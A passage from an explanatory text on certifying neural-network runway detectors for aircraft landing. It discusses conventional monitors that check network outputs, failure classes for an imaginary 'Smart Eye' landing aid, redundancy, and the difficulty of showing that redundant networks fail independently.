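Two standard techniques for checking a calculation are not available either. The first is to reverse the calculation. A program can check a square root by squaring it, but no one can calculate the original photograph from the runway position that a network derived from it. The second is to check relations that must always hold, such as that an aircraft's fuel doesn't increase in flight. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* notes that these are difficult to express for machine learning.

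However, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose the runway detector marks a frozen river two kilometres from the airport as the runway. A conventional program can compare the marked position with the runway's surveyed position and reject it without analysing the picture. Engineers can write requirements for this program, trace its code and test it to level A, which reduces the certification burden for this kind of error.

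The comparison is only as accurate as its independent source. If satellite navigation is accurate to 50 metres, the check will catch the river error but not an error of 20 metres, which could put the wheels on the grass. If the source were accurate enough to catch every dangerous error, the aircraft could steer by it and would not need the detector. If the applicant installs the detector for use when satellite signals fail, the check will be unavailable when the detector is most needed.

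Rejecting an output must also be safe. A pilot who loses the runway position high above the ground can climb away and try again, but soon after touchdown this is no longer possible. A monitor that raises many false alarms can then be dangerous, so the applicant has to limit them as well as missed errors.

### Starting from the failure conditions

The right monitor therefore depends on what the aircraft is doing and what other information it has. Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén conclude in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies* that engineers should begin with the possible failures of the whole system, not with a network that happens to perform well. They illustrate this with the Smart Eye, an imaginary device that helps pilots land in haze by telling them which runway lights, surfaces and markings it has found. The pilot has to identify certain objects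 before descending below the decision height, and again 100 feet above the touchdown zone.

| Failure of the Smart Eye | Class |
|---|---|
| It finds no object before the decision height | Minor |
| It loses an object below the decision height | Major |
| It loses an object below 100 feet | Hazardous |
| It matches an object to the wrong place on the ground | Catastrophic |

In the first three cases, the pilot breaks off the landing. In the last, the pilot can't detect the error and may fly into the ground, so the system needs level A. The classification led to two protections. A second complete system on standby protects against loss, because a single system could not meet the requirement for hazardous failures with the example's invented failure rates. A conventional comparison protects against wrong matches by checking each object against a database of the airport's lights, surfaces and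 markings.

In Forsberg and colleagues' fault tree, a wrong object reaches the pilot only if the network and the database are both wrong, which they call extremely unlikely. But the fault tree leaves out a possible error. A network that has learned that threshold lights always stand at the end of a runway might report them in fog too thick for any camera to pick them up. The database would confirm that lights exist at that position, but the pilot needs to know whether they are visible.

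The Smart Eye also gives its two networks different tasks, which is unusual. One looks for surfaces and markings, mainly with an infrared camera, and the other looks for lights, mainly with a low-light camera. The rules allow a pilot to descend on the basis of lights alone or of surfaces and markings alone, so one network can be enough if the other fails in unfamiliar weather. This seems more promising than giving both networks the same task, since networks that look for different objects with different sensors have fewer errors in common. Forsberg and colleagues have not tested the idea.

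They found that the conventional safety assessment can accommodate neural networks except for one difficult step, the common-mode analysis, which has to establish that redundant parts are independent. Two networks trained differently for the same goal may still produce the same false detections and miss the same objects. Hardware adds to the difficulty because some commercial AI accelerators save power by calculating only approximately, and a designer has to find out whether this affects the result.

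The Smart Eye leaves out obstacle detection, the runway detector's most important task close to the ground. No database records where a truck will be standing, so detections cannot simply be compared with stored data. Forsberg and colleagues suggest using three or more diverse networks instead, and the applicant would again have to show how rarely they all miss the same obstacle.
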